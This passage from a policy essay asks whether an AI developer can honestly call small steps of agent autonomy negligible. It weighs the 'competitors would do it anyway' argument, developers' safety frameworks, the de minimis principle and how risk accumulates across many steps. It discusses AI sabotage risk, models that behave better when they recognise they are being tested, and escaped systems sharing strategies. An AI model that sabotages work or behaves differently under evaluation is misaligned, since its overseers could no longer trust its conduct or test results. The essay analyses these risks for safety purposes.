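The company's response somewhat supports Jedlička, since an incident led people to slow down and withdraw a permission. But the September pause lasted only eleven days, so it is weak evidence about whether people would resist a loss of influence that took decades.

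This evidence is also biased, because companies can disclose only the effects they notice. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that harms which build up through everyday use are harder to recognise and trace to a cause, but that this doesn't make them less important. If people are losing influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, the permissions that caused this would probably not appear in any incident report, because each agent would have done what its owner asked.

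## Whether a step matters if competitors would take it anyway

A developer can admit that a step of autonomy adds to the risk of catastrophe and still argue that holding back would be pointless because a competitor will take the step instead. According to this replacement claim, if the developer refuses its agent network access, a competitor will grant the same access to a similar agent, the same customers will use it, and everyone will be in as much danger as if the developer had granted it.

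If competitors would take the step anyway, the averaging argument does not apply. A torturer who stays at home leaves the dial one notch lower, and he can use the average harm per notch to estimate how much harm he prevented. But if someone else turns the dial in his place, it ends up where it would have been if he had turned it himself.

### Anthropic's argument against stopping alone

The best case for the claim comes from Anthropic. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause, regardless of what other companies did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from the stricter measures it recommends to the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow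 those measures if other companies don't.

Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so the world could still be unsafe even if Anthropic made its own models safe. Stopping alone might make things worse. If a careful company paused to work on safeguards while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Other companies would then have taken a more dangerous step in place of the one it gave up. Anthropic says this situation has not arisen yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

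This argument is much stronger against a company-wide pause than against forgoing a single step. A company that stops training for a year may no longer be able to compete, while one that keeps a confirmation prompt will at most annoy some customers. A developer might reply that giving up a thousand such steps would leave it far behind, and it would probably be right. But if it adds up the commercial cost of holding back over the whole series, it has to add up the risk over the whole series too.

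The old promise also had a use that did not depend on competitors. According to *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post by someone who helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023, one aim was to make companies prepare safeguards faster. A company that had publicly said that training a model without certain safeguards was unsafe would be embarrassed not to have them ready, though less so if it could point to its competitors. Anthropic now tries to keep up the pressure by publishing safety goals and grading its own progress, but the goals are not hard commitments.

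### The conditions Anthropic attaches

Anthropic has made the argument harder to use quietly. It says it will acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. If it finds that the risk from the whole industry is high and defends going ahead partly by comparison with competitors, it must also explain:

- how its models and safeguards compare with theirs
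- how the comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits, if any, come from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve these risk reports. When marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must also approve the report, which gives more people a chance to object. But the executives presumably decide whether marginal risk has played a major role, and a board can approve a mistaken estimate.

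Anthropic has also made promises about models that cross its threshold for automated research, covering two situations in which the replacement claim would plainly fail. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their safety measures and delay until it has done so.

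Most of the difficult cases probably fall between these two, with several companies close together and at least one not clearly safe. One such company is enough to stop the second promise from applying. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not promise to.

These promises may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which Anthropic said it had met its research threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. Anthropic was uncertain whether its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, but thought it had not. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). If so, Anthropic will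 seldom have clear evidence of a safe lead.

### What other companies allow themselves

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them, including Anthropic, compared their own risks with those of competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, it could loosen them if another developer had crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world.

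OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework, so this clause may not last.

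Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, but still said that some measures would protect society only if all relevant organisations took them. It might also accept weaker security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security. That is reasonable as far as theft is concerned, because thieves gain little by stealing a model if they can download an equally good one.

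Meta went furthest in its February 2025 framework, which counts a model as a critical risk only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. This safety rule is close to the second premise of the no-difference argument. Suppose two companies each have a model that could help the same group build a biological weapon. If either company withheld its model, the group would use the other, so neither model uniquely enables the attack and both would pass. Parfit's two shooters would pass for the same reason. The rule would still restrict the first company to develop such a model, at least if no competitor was about to catch up, but it would not restrict the second. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

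### What a company would have to establish

These clauses are mostly about safeguards on very capable models, but a developer that wants to remove a confirmation prompt because a competitor has done so faces the same questions. Williams and colleagues argue that it would have to establish three things:

1. The competitor's model has crossed the relevant capability threshold.
2. The competitor's safeguards are not equivalent to its own.
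3. Lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

The first is hard to establish even for a company's own models, as Anthropic has found. For a competitor's model, the company may have to rely on press releases and published test results, which can be incomplete or exaggerated.

Safeguards are even harder to compare, because companies keep some of them confidential and different methods can work equally well. For example, a competitor who tried Claude Code's automatic mode might not realise that a classifier had replaced the requests for approval, and might conclude that Anthropic had simply removed a safeguard.

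A company under commercial pressure is likely to overrate its competitor's model and underrate the competitor's safeguards, because both errors allow it to relax. Uncertainty also builds up. If a company is 80% sure of each of the three points, and they are independent, it is only about 51% sure of all three.

Whether the third point holds depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions for the total risk to stay the same. People who want to misuse a model must know about the competitor's less protected one. They must be able to switch to it easily, which may not be possible if they have to run it on their own computers. They must also gain nothing from using both models together, which Williams and colleagues consider unlikely because models have different strengths.

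A second company that lowers its safeguards will usually increase the total risk of accidents, such as bad medical advice, because it exposes its own customers as well.

### Taking a step instead of a competitor, or as well as one

Williams and colleagues think total risk is least likely to stay the same for autonomy risks, such as loss of control. They point out that if one system has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, two such systems could double the risk. If the chances are independent, the exact figure for two systems is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, and for ten it is about 9.6%.

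The true figure could be lower or higher. A second system may add almost no risk if it shares a flaw with the first that would appear in exactly the same circumstances. But if several systems escaped, they might exchange code and strategies or make each other's behaviour worse.

"A competitor will do it anyway" can mean two things. If it means the competitor will grant network access whatever the developer does, then the developer's own agent is a second source of danger. The replacement claim is true only if the competitor's risk rises by as much as the developer's falls.

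Suppose that granting the access adds 1 in 100,000 to the probability that everyone dies, or 80,000 expected deaths. Suppose also that the risk is proportional to how much people use the agent. If the developer holds back, a share *m* of that use moves to a competitor that grants the access, and each hour of use there is *c* times as dangerous. Holding back then prevents

80,000 × (1 − *m* × *c*) expected deaths.

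| What happens if the developer holds back | *m* | *c* | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| All use moves to an equally careful competitor | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 60% moves to an equally careful competitor | 0.6 | 1 | 32,000 |
| No use moves | 0 | any | 80,000 |
| All use moves to a less careful competitor | 1 | 1.5 | −40,000 |
| 60% moves to a less careful competitor | 0.6 | 1.5 | 8,000 |

The first row shows full replacement, where the developer is right that holding back changes nothing. The second shows partial replacement, which makes the step less important but still leaves 32,000 expected deaths. Anthropic worries about the fourth row, where holding back does harm. Even if the competitor's agent is one and a half times as dangerous, holding back does more harm than good only if more than two-thirds of the use moves to it.

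A developer is also unlikely to be certain that competitors would fully replace it. If it thinks there is a 95% chance that all the use would move to an equally careful competitor and a 5% chance that none would, holding back still prevents 4,000 expected deaths.

Some steps involve no customers who could switch to a competitor. A company that lets its own agents run unattended while they train its next model adds its own danger to any that competitors create by doing the same. It is harder to believe that competitors would fully replace that danger if the company held back, unless it would then lose its position to a more reckless company.

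Refusing a step may only delay it. Suppose all the use would move to an equally careful competitor after six weeks. If the danger is spread evenly over two years, after which better safeguards will remove it, the delay cuts 104 weeks of danger to 98 and prevents about 4,600 expected deaths. If the two years instead begin six weeks later, the total danger is unchanged, and the value of the delay depends on what people do with the time.

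### How small increases spread through an industry

Williams and colleagues think safety standards could fall even if every company made these comparisons perfectly. The fall could be sudden if one company abandoned its safeguards and the others followed to avoid losing business. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer is meant to prevent this. But the promise sets OpenAI's minimum just above the least careful company's safeguards, so the minimum falls if those safeguards get worse.

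Standards could also fall slowly, through changes that each company reasonably thinks are too small to worry about. Suppose ten companies each lower their safeguards ten times, and each change adds a tenth of a percentage point to the probability of catastrophe. Together they have added ten percentage points. Every company may have been right about its own changes, but nobody kept track of the total. Williams and colleagues think this outcome is especially plausible without a regulator to do so.

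Courts have dealt with similar excuses. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker employed over his career at five asbestos mines, none of which protects him. Exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company could argue that its failure made no difference, because he would have become ill from the other four. This is correct under the usual legal test of causation, by which a defendant caused a harm only if it would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. But courts in some jurisdictions would drop that test and hold each company liable.

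The example undermines the idea that it makes no sense to hold anyone responsible without showing that they made a difference. It doesn't settle the moral question, because courts have other reasons for holding the companies liable, since otherwise a man harmed by five negligent employers would get nothing from any of them. Liability also gives a company a financial reason to take a precaution even if its competitors won't, because it may have to pay for the harm anyway.

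This reason is stronger for ordinary AI harms than for catastrophe. After mass death there may be no functioning court, and a company can't pay more than it owns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls liability vital but thinks it isn't enough alone, because the incentives are misaligned. Amodei also wants both regulation and liability, and would divide responsibility according to fault.

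Liability may also discourage companies from being candid about risks, which would be unfortunate. Williams and colleagues warn that if a company recognises a risk, installs safeguards and later weakens them because of a competitor, it will find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. By that reasoning, Anthropic's promise to acknowledge significant absolute risks could be used against it in court.

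### Experiments on the excuse

Economists have tested whether people behave worse when they can tell themselves the harm will happen anyway. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech offered people money if they agreed to the killing of a mouse. Some people decided alone about one mouse, while others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, where eight mice died if at least one member agreed. A significantly larger share agreed in the groups.

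The three economists found the same pattern when the decision was about a charity instead of mice, and the effect grew when people took part a second time. They also asked people how likely they thought their own choice was to make a difference, and concluded that these beliefs were a main cause of the result.

People in the groups may have calculated correctly. Suppose each of the other seven members has an even chance of agreeing. The eighth person's choice matters only if all seven refuse, a 1 in 128 chance. Agreeing then kills eight mice, so the expected harm is a sixteenth of a mouse, compared with one mouse for someone deciding alone. But if each of the others has only a 1 in 10 chance of agreeing, all seven will refuse about 48% of the time, and agreeing kills nearly four mice in expectation. If each person's chance of agreeing is below roughly 1 in 4, the eighth person has more reason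 to refuse in the group than alone. The excuse that someone else would agree anyway therefore depends on judging the others accurately, and anyone who wants the money has a motive to overestimate how likely they are to agree.

If each person has an even chance of agreeing, about half the mice die when people decide alone. When one agreement in a group of eight is enough to kill all eight mice, they all die in 255 out of 256 groups. AI developers would be in the same position if a single company's step were enough for a catastrophe. Their position would be worse if further steps added further danger, because a second person's agreement killed no more mice under the group rule.

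Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir studied the replacement excuse more directly in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023). They compared people's willingness to take a selfish action when someone else could take it if they refused, and when nobody else could. People were more inclined to act selfishly when someone else could step in, but only if no social norm classified the action as immoral.

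The two experiments can show when people act on the excuse, but not whether it is a good one. Unlike people in a laboratory, companies make decisions through committees, can lose customers or staff over those decisions, and have far more money at stake. These differences could make the excuse either weaker or stronger. The effect grew with experience, which is at least a warning for companies that make such decisions every month.

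Bartling and Özdemir's result about norms seems more likely to apply here. Hardly anyone thinks it immoral to remove a confirmation prompt, so a developer may find the excuse easy to accept. If the industry came to regard certain permissions as unacceptable without safeguards, the excuse might become much less persuasive. A published clause that lets a company relax its safeguards when a competitor does could work against such a norm by making the excuse look respectable.

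### Whether competitors' decisions are fixed

Anthropic defines a marginal risk argument as one that takes account of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" matters because a developer's decisions may affect what its competitors do. Amodei has long argued that such decisions do affect competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes what he calls a race to the top, in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and others copy it. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice.

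If Anthropic has that much influence over its competitors, it can't simply assume, as the replacement claim does, that they will take every step it gives up. The influence and the replacement claim are compatible if competitors copy precautions that are easy to adopt but not pauses that would set them back, which seems plausible. But keeping a confirmation prompt or withholding a permission is often easy, so a developer has the best chance of setting an example with precautions like these.

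Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic has induced others to race by racing to build superintelligence itself, and that its safety standards are not nearly high enough to justify this. If he is right, a developer that takes a step because competitors would have taken it anyway may be part of the reason they take the next one.

Anthropic's recent conduct suggests that it does not believe the strongest form of the replacement claim, since it would have no reason to accept delays if it thought holding back changed nothing. In April 2026, Anthropic said that it could pause even where its policy did not require it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had put off the first stage of training its next generation of models from November until at least January, to protect the models better against theft and improve their alignment, though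 no incident had forced it to. Constantin reports that Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that guard against misuse, and that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race.

Competitors' response so far is mixed. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards on the same day, and *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. But OpenAI had already paused some of its own training in September, so its proposal does not show that it was following Anthropic. Constantin notes that a day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

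Amodei still thinks that stopping altogether is infeasible, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. He wants Congress to slow down all the leading US companies instead. If each of several companies would hold back provided the others did, the claim that competitors would take the step anyway may be true for each of them, but it is no argument against a rule that binds them all. A developer that sincerely relies on this claim should therefore want such a rule, and one that lobbies against the rule is helping to make the claim true.

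A developer can also test the claim that competitors would take a small step anyway by withholding a permission for a few months. If competitors grant the permission and the developer's users leave for them, the claim was right about that permission. If neither happens, the developer has learned that the step depended on its own decision.

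## When a developer can honestly call its own step negligible

A developer may still call a step negligible even if its competitors would not take the step in its place. Whether that is honest depends on what the developer means by "negligible" and how many of its other steps it leaves out of the assessment.

### Four meanings of "negligible"

A developer that calls a step negligible could mean any of the following:

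1. The step has no effect on the probability of catastrophe.
2. The step has an effect, but one too small to measure.
3. The probability that the step leads to catastrophe is low enough to ignore.
4. The step adds a risk, but its benefits outweigh it.

Different claims that a step is negligible need different evidence. A developer can show that a step has no effect only by tracing everything the step allows, which is possible for a text editor on a disconnected computer. It only has to run a good test and find nothing to show that an effect is too small to measure. A claim that harm is unlikely needs an upper limit on its probability, and a claim that the benefits outweigh the risks needs an estimate of both.

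A test that finds no fault does not prove that there is none. Suppose removing a prompt introduces a fault that shows up in one run out of 100,000, and the developer tests 10,000 runs. The chance that the fault never appears is 0.99999 to the power of 10,000, or about 90%. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the developer would need about 300,000 runs, all realistic enough to trigger it.

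Searches of past records have the same weakness. Anthropic searched its records for cybersecurity incidents involving its models, but missed some transcripts in which the models turned out to have had internet access. In August 2026, while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic noticed the gap and found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found the same four incidents. The second search is much better evidence than the first, but the first might have looked convincing too.

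An effect can also be hard to measure because a lot of similar harm is already happening. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, repeat an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson about three equally dangerous substances, each of which adds half a percentage point to a person's chance of dying. Each kills about five of every 1,000 people exposed. Where almost nobody would otherwise have died, investigators can name the victims. Where ten would have died anyway, they can tell that the substance caused five of the fifteen deaths, but not which five. Where a hundred would have died anyway, they can't distinguish the extra five from chance. Similarly, if AI systems were already causing many serious incidents, the harm added by one more permission would be harder to detect, but the permission would be no safer.

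When Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer in 2024, it admitted that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer, which its own rules required it to measure. It had relied on rough predictions instead and judged that this posed "minimal risk at present", because capabilities were improving smoothly. That judgement may have been sound, but it rested on a view about the pace of progress rather than a measured margin.

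Accepting a risk is different from ignoring it. As Lundgren and Stefánsson point out, a patient may accept a high risk of side effects because a medicine is likely to help, but nobody would call that risk negligible. A developer may have a good reason to remove a prompt, such as saving users millions of hours, but it should give that reason instead of saying there is no risk to discuss.

### Ignoring small probabilities

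Most people drive to the shops without considering that they might die on the way. The philosopher Martin Smith uses the risk of a fatal car accident to show how common it is to ignore small risks. Risk managers call this the *de minimis* principle, after a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. One version of the principle allows a person to ignore a risk if its probability is below some limit, while another applies the limit to the expected harm.

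Lundgren and Stefánsson explain that the philosopher Martin Peterson reviewed several ways to set the limit and rejected three of them. The first would ignore risks no greater than those that occur in nature, but some natural risks, such as radon gas, are serious, and other risks have no natural counterpart. Losing control of AI systems is one of these. The second would ignore risks if nobody could ever establish whether the harm had occurred, but Hansson's substances show that this is a mistake. The third would pick a number, such as one in a million, but it is hard to see why a risk of 1 in a million should be ignorable when one of 1.00001 in a million is not. Peterson concluded that the limit is vague, although some risks are clearly below it.

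Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that even a vague limit must depend on how many people bear the risk. A one-in-a-trillion chance of death seems trivial, but if 10²⁰ people each faced it, about 100 million would die.

Their main objection is that the principle gives different verdicts depending on how one divides up a risk. Suppose a chemical gives each of 10 million people a one-in-a-million chance of death, and these people live in 10,000 towns of 1,000. The chance that somebody dies in any one town is about 0.1%, so every town council might decide to ignore it. But about ten people will die across the country, and the chance that nobody does is only about 1 in 22,000. If a nearly certain death is not negligible, the councils are collectively wrong to ignore the risk.

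The limit could instead apply to the whole population, but a regulator would then have to consider everyone the chemical will ever affect, along with the other chemicals that companies will introduce later. Lundgren and Stefánsson think nobody with ordinary knowledge could do this. So the principle either permits ignoring a sure death or is too difficult to serve its purpose of saving people effort.

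Steps of autonomy can be divided in the same way. A developer that ignores any risk below one in a million can't ignore a step that adds a risk of one in 100,000. But it could grant the agent the same permissions in eleven smaller steps, each adding slightly less than one in a million, and ignore them all.

*Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) responds to the risk researchers Aven and Seif, who defend the principle as useful in practice. The practical defence has some force, because a regulator who studied every trace of every chemical would never finish. It is weaker for a developer, which decides on its own steps and could keep a list of them without predicting what thousands of strangers will do.

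Lundgren and Stefánsson also object to ignoring small risks completely. In their example, an analyst ranks two playground paints by health risk alone. The paints are identical except that one might cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the analyst ignores that risk because it is small, the paints rank equally, even though the safer one is obviously better. Similarly, if keeping a confirmation prompt had no drawbacks, even a minute risk would be a reason to keep it. Most prompts do have drawbacks, though, and the developer then has to weigh those against the risk.

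Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* offers a different version, which judges whether a risk can be ignored by how abnormal its outcome would be rather than how improbable. Roughly, the more an outcome would call for an explanation, the more abnormal it is. Lundgren and Stefánsson's *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023) gives three arguments against the theory, and Smith has replied to them. Even if Smith is right, the theory would be hard to apply to AI agents. People have driven cars for over a century and know what a normal journey is like, but nobody has comparable experience of agents that run for months.

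### A thousand steps at 1 in 100,000

Suppose each step has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, whatever happens with the others. The chance that one step causes no catastrophe is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* steps all cause none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 1 in 100,000, the total probability is about 1 in 10,000 after ten steps and 0.995% after 1,000 steps. Multiplying *p* by the number of steps gives nearly the same results, but it substantially overstates the probability when the total is large. After 100,000 steps, multiplying gives 100%, while the correct figure is 63%.

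The averaging argument divided the risk of the whole series among its steps. This formula instead calculates the total risk from an estimate for one step, and it holds only if the steps are independent.

Multiplying the risk of one step by the number of steps sometimes gives too high a figure. Suppose the only danger is a hidden flaw in the classifier that replaced the prompts. There is a 1 in 100,000 chance that the flaw exists, and any one of the steps would expose it. Taking all 1,000 steps is then no more dangerous than taking one. Doubts about the estimate have a similar effect if they apply to every step at once. If a developer is 99% sure that its steps are harmless but thinks there is a 1% chance that each carries a risk of 1 in 1,000, the average risk for a single step is still 1 in 100,000, but the total risk after 1,000 steps is 0.63% instead of 1%.

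At other times the figure is too low. The agent in the earlier example is dangerous only if it has both network access and permission to run overnight. A developer that tested each permission alone would put *p* at zero for each, and the formula would then give zero for the pair, although together they add 1%.

The total risk can also be higher than it looks because a permission usually stays in force. If each permission carries a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year, then 1,000 permissions that last ten years have 10,000 chances to go wrong, and the total risk is about 9.5%. A developer's probability is therefore incomplete unless it includes the period it covers.

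### One developer's steps as a single act

Anyone using the formula has to decide what to count in *n*. A developer controls its own steps, even if it can reasonably say that it doesn't control its competitors'. Spiekermann makes this point about carbon emissions, drawing on work by the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou. A short drive may have no perceptible effect, but one can also describe it as part of a larger act that may do perceptible harm, such as everything the driver emits in a year. This doesn't apply to torturers who each press a button only once, because none of them performs such a larger act.

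Developers do. Suppose one of them takes 300 of the 1,000 steps in six releases of 50 each, and that the steps are independent, with a risk of 1 in 100,000 that everyone dies. It could report the risk in three ways:

| What the developer judges | Steps | Probability of catastrophe | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| One release | 50 | about 1 in 2,000 | about 4 million |
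| Its whole policy | 300 | about 3 in 1,000 | about 24 million |

Adding a developer's steps together doesn't make any one of them more dangerous. If the developer weighs expected harm against expected benefit, it hardly matters whether it assesses each step or the whole release, because the benefits add up along with the risks, as they do for Ms. Lavish's drives. The choice matters a great deal if the developer ignores any risk below a limit. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, it could ignore every step but would have to consider even one release. A developer that adds up its own steps therefore can't excuse them by saying that each risk is too small to consider, though it can still argue that the benefits are worth the risk.

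Judging each step separately still helps, because an engineer who looks at one permission can ask exactly what it will let the agent reach, whereas a review of 300 changes could easily miss the one that matters. But someone who looks only at single steps will never see what they add up to, and may miss how they combine.

A release is a convenient unit because companies already test new models before releasing them, but it is somewhat arbitrary because a developer can change an agent's permissions without releasing a model. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy requires a separate risk analysis if the company publicly deploys a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. This comparison is sensible because small unanalysed improvements will eventually add up to a significant one. But the test considers only capability, so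 removing prompts from an existing model would not trigger it.

The same policy also requires a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not there is a new model, which comes closer to assessing the combined effect of small steps. Each report covers the company's actions as well as its models, and must discuss noteworthy changes to its safeguards since the last report. A careless company could still decide that none of 300 small changes was noteworthy.

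Sometimes a developer settles many steps with one decision, such as a rule to remove any approval prompt that users accept more than 95% of the time. Because the rule is a single decision, nobody needs to argue about whether separate acts form a larger one. The developer can ask which prompts the rule will remove and what the agent will be able to do once they are all gone.

### How developers word their findings

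Anthropic's reports are among the most explicit that any developer has published about the size of such risks. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and published an update for Claude Mythos Preview in April. In June, the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 gave two different ratings until Anthropic (2026) corrected one. The August rating comes from Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

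| Date | What the rating covers | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low", but higher than before |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 | "very low", corrected from "low" |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | "low", raised from "very low" |

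Anthropic deserves credit for declining to call the risk negligible even when it rated it very low. But the ratings have no numbers, so a reader can't tell whether "very low" means 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. The risk rose between February and April but stayed in the "very low" category. A scale this coarse can hide many small increases, just as a victim who can only answer "yes" or "no" when asked if he is in pain can't report that the pain is growing. The rating did eventually change, and Axios reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason.

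In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), "very low" describes the chance of something extremely serious, because the report concentrates on sabotage that could increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. The report also says Anthropic will use two baselines. The first is the risk that its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. The second, called "absolute", is the risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. The second is useful here because it includes the effect of everyone doing the same, which the no-difference argument leaves out.

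The report also describes the two ends of a series of steps. If models could not reliably do complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing their work, Anthropic would consider catastrophic sabotage very unlikely. If models routinely did such work with very little oversight, as senior employees do, Anthropic would consider sabotage of this kind "highly plausible", depending on the models' goals and how well people monitored them. Most steps of autonomy move a system from the first situation towards the second. So by Anthropic's own account, the whole series can matter a great deal, and a developer that calls one step negligible needs to explain why that step is different.

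In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) found strong reassurance about harms that would require a model to work reliably and evade detection for a long time, but less about harms that "could result from one-off actions". A one-off action may need only a single permission.

METR has reviewed several of these documents, beginning with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than usual, and METR noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested there could be more. METR also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks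 without a major incident. That record is reasonable to consider, but it is weak evidence about dangers that would take months to appear or that depend on permissions the model doesn't yet have.

The disagreement was sharper over another part of the February report, where Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The conclusion could still be true, but a developer that relies on a rating to approve dozens of small steps with little scrutiny needs adequate support for that rating.

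The February report also claims that Anthropic's work passes "a societal cost-benefit test", citing the low risks and the benefits of having the company at the frontier. It keeps that claim separate from its ratings, so a critic can accept one and reject the other.

A new model can sound like a small step when it is compared with an unusually large one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the August report's description of an internal model, Model 2, as only "somewhat more capable" than Mythos 5, and not a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. He replies that the earlier jump was equal to several releases, so a model could fall well short of it and still be a large advance.

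OpenAI's August statement about Astra, by contrast, was framed in terms of thresholds. By itself, a threshold for hacking ability measures what a model can do, not how likely a catastrophe is or how much a new permission would add to that likelihood. OpenAI's later proposal for structured safety arguments would come closer to estimating these if developers included their own accumulated steps in the arguments.

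### Whether people notice gradual decline

If people overlook a decline because it happens slowly, a developer might sincerely believe that its steps are negligible long after that has stopped being true. The best-known experiments on this are in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009). In the first, 76 people looked at pictures of a jar of pennies and approved or rejected someone else's estimate of how much money it held. They had to sign a statement that they honestly believed an approved estimate was accurate to within 10%.

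The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the others, the estimates rose by 40 cents a round until they also reached $14, and the last six rounds were the same for both groups. Participants earned 4% of any estimate they approved, but risked a $5 penalty if the computer checked it, which happened one time in ten. Gino and Bazerman reported that across four studies, people were less likely to criticise the cheating when it had grown gradually, partly because they didn't notice it.

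That finding no longer has much support. Bazerman took part in a direct replication of one representative study, which did not confirm the original result. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers disclose the source of the data in their joint papers, that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stood by them. The site also records that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that Bazerman never had the raw data.

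A separate set of four experiments by David Welsh, Lisa Ordóñez and colleagues examined people's own behaviour. People who got away with minor infractions found it easier to justify more serious ones, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*. This is closer to a developer judging its own steps, but removing a prompt is not usually a misdeed, and companies can write down what they have done. The case for adding up steps rests on the arithmetic, which holds whether or not people tend to notice gradual change.

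### What an honest claim would state

A developer that calls its step negligible should be able to say:

- which of the four meanings it has in mind
- what it is comparing the step with, and over what period
- how many similar steps it has taken or plans to take, and what they add up to
- what evidence it has, and how likely that evidence would be if the step were dangerous
- which later changes would make the claim out of date.

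For the coding agent, this might take only a paragraph. The developer could say that 10,000 test runs revealed no new failures, though the tests could easily have missed a failure that occurs fewer than three times in 10,000 runs. It could add that this is the 40th prompt it has removed this year, that the agent has network access but can't spend money, and that it is going ahead because the prompt took up a lot of users' time and rarely stopped anything. That last point is a claim about benefits, and calling the step "negligible" would add nothing to it. The word does fit the text editor on a disconnected computer, as long as the computer stays disconnected.

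Someone could reasonably object that this is too much to ask for every trivial change. A company may alter its agents many times a day. Engineers who had to write a safety argument for the colour of a button would soon do it as mechanically as users approve prompts, and might be less careful with a dangerous change. The burden would also fall hardest on small developers with few staff. And a review adds expected harm if it delays a change that makes the agent safer.

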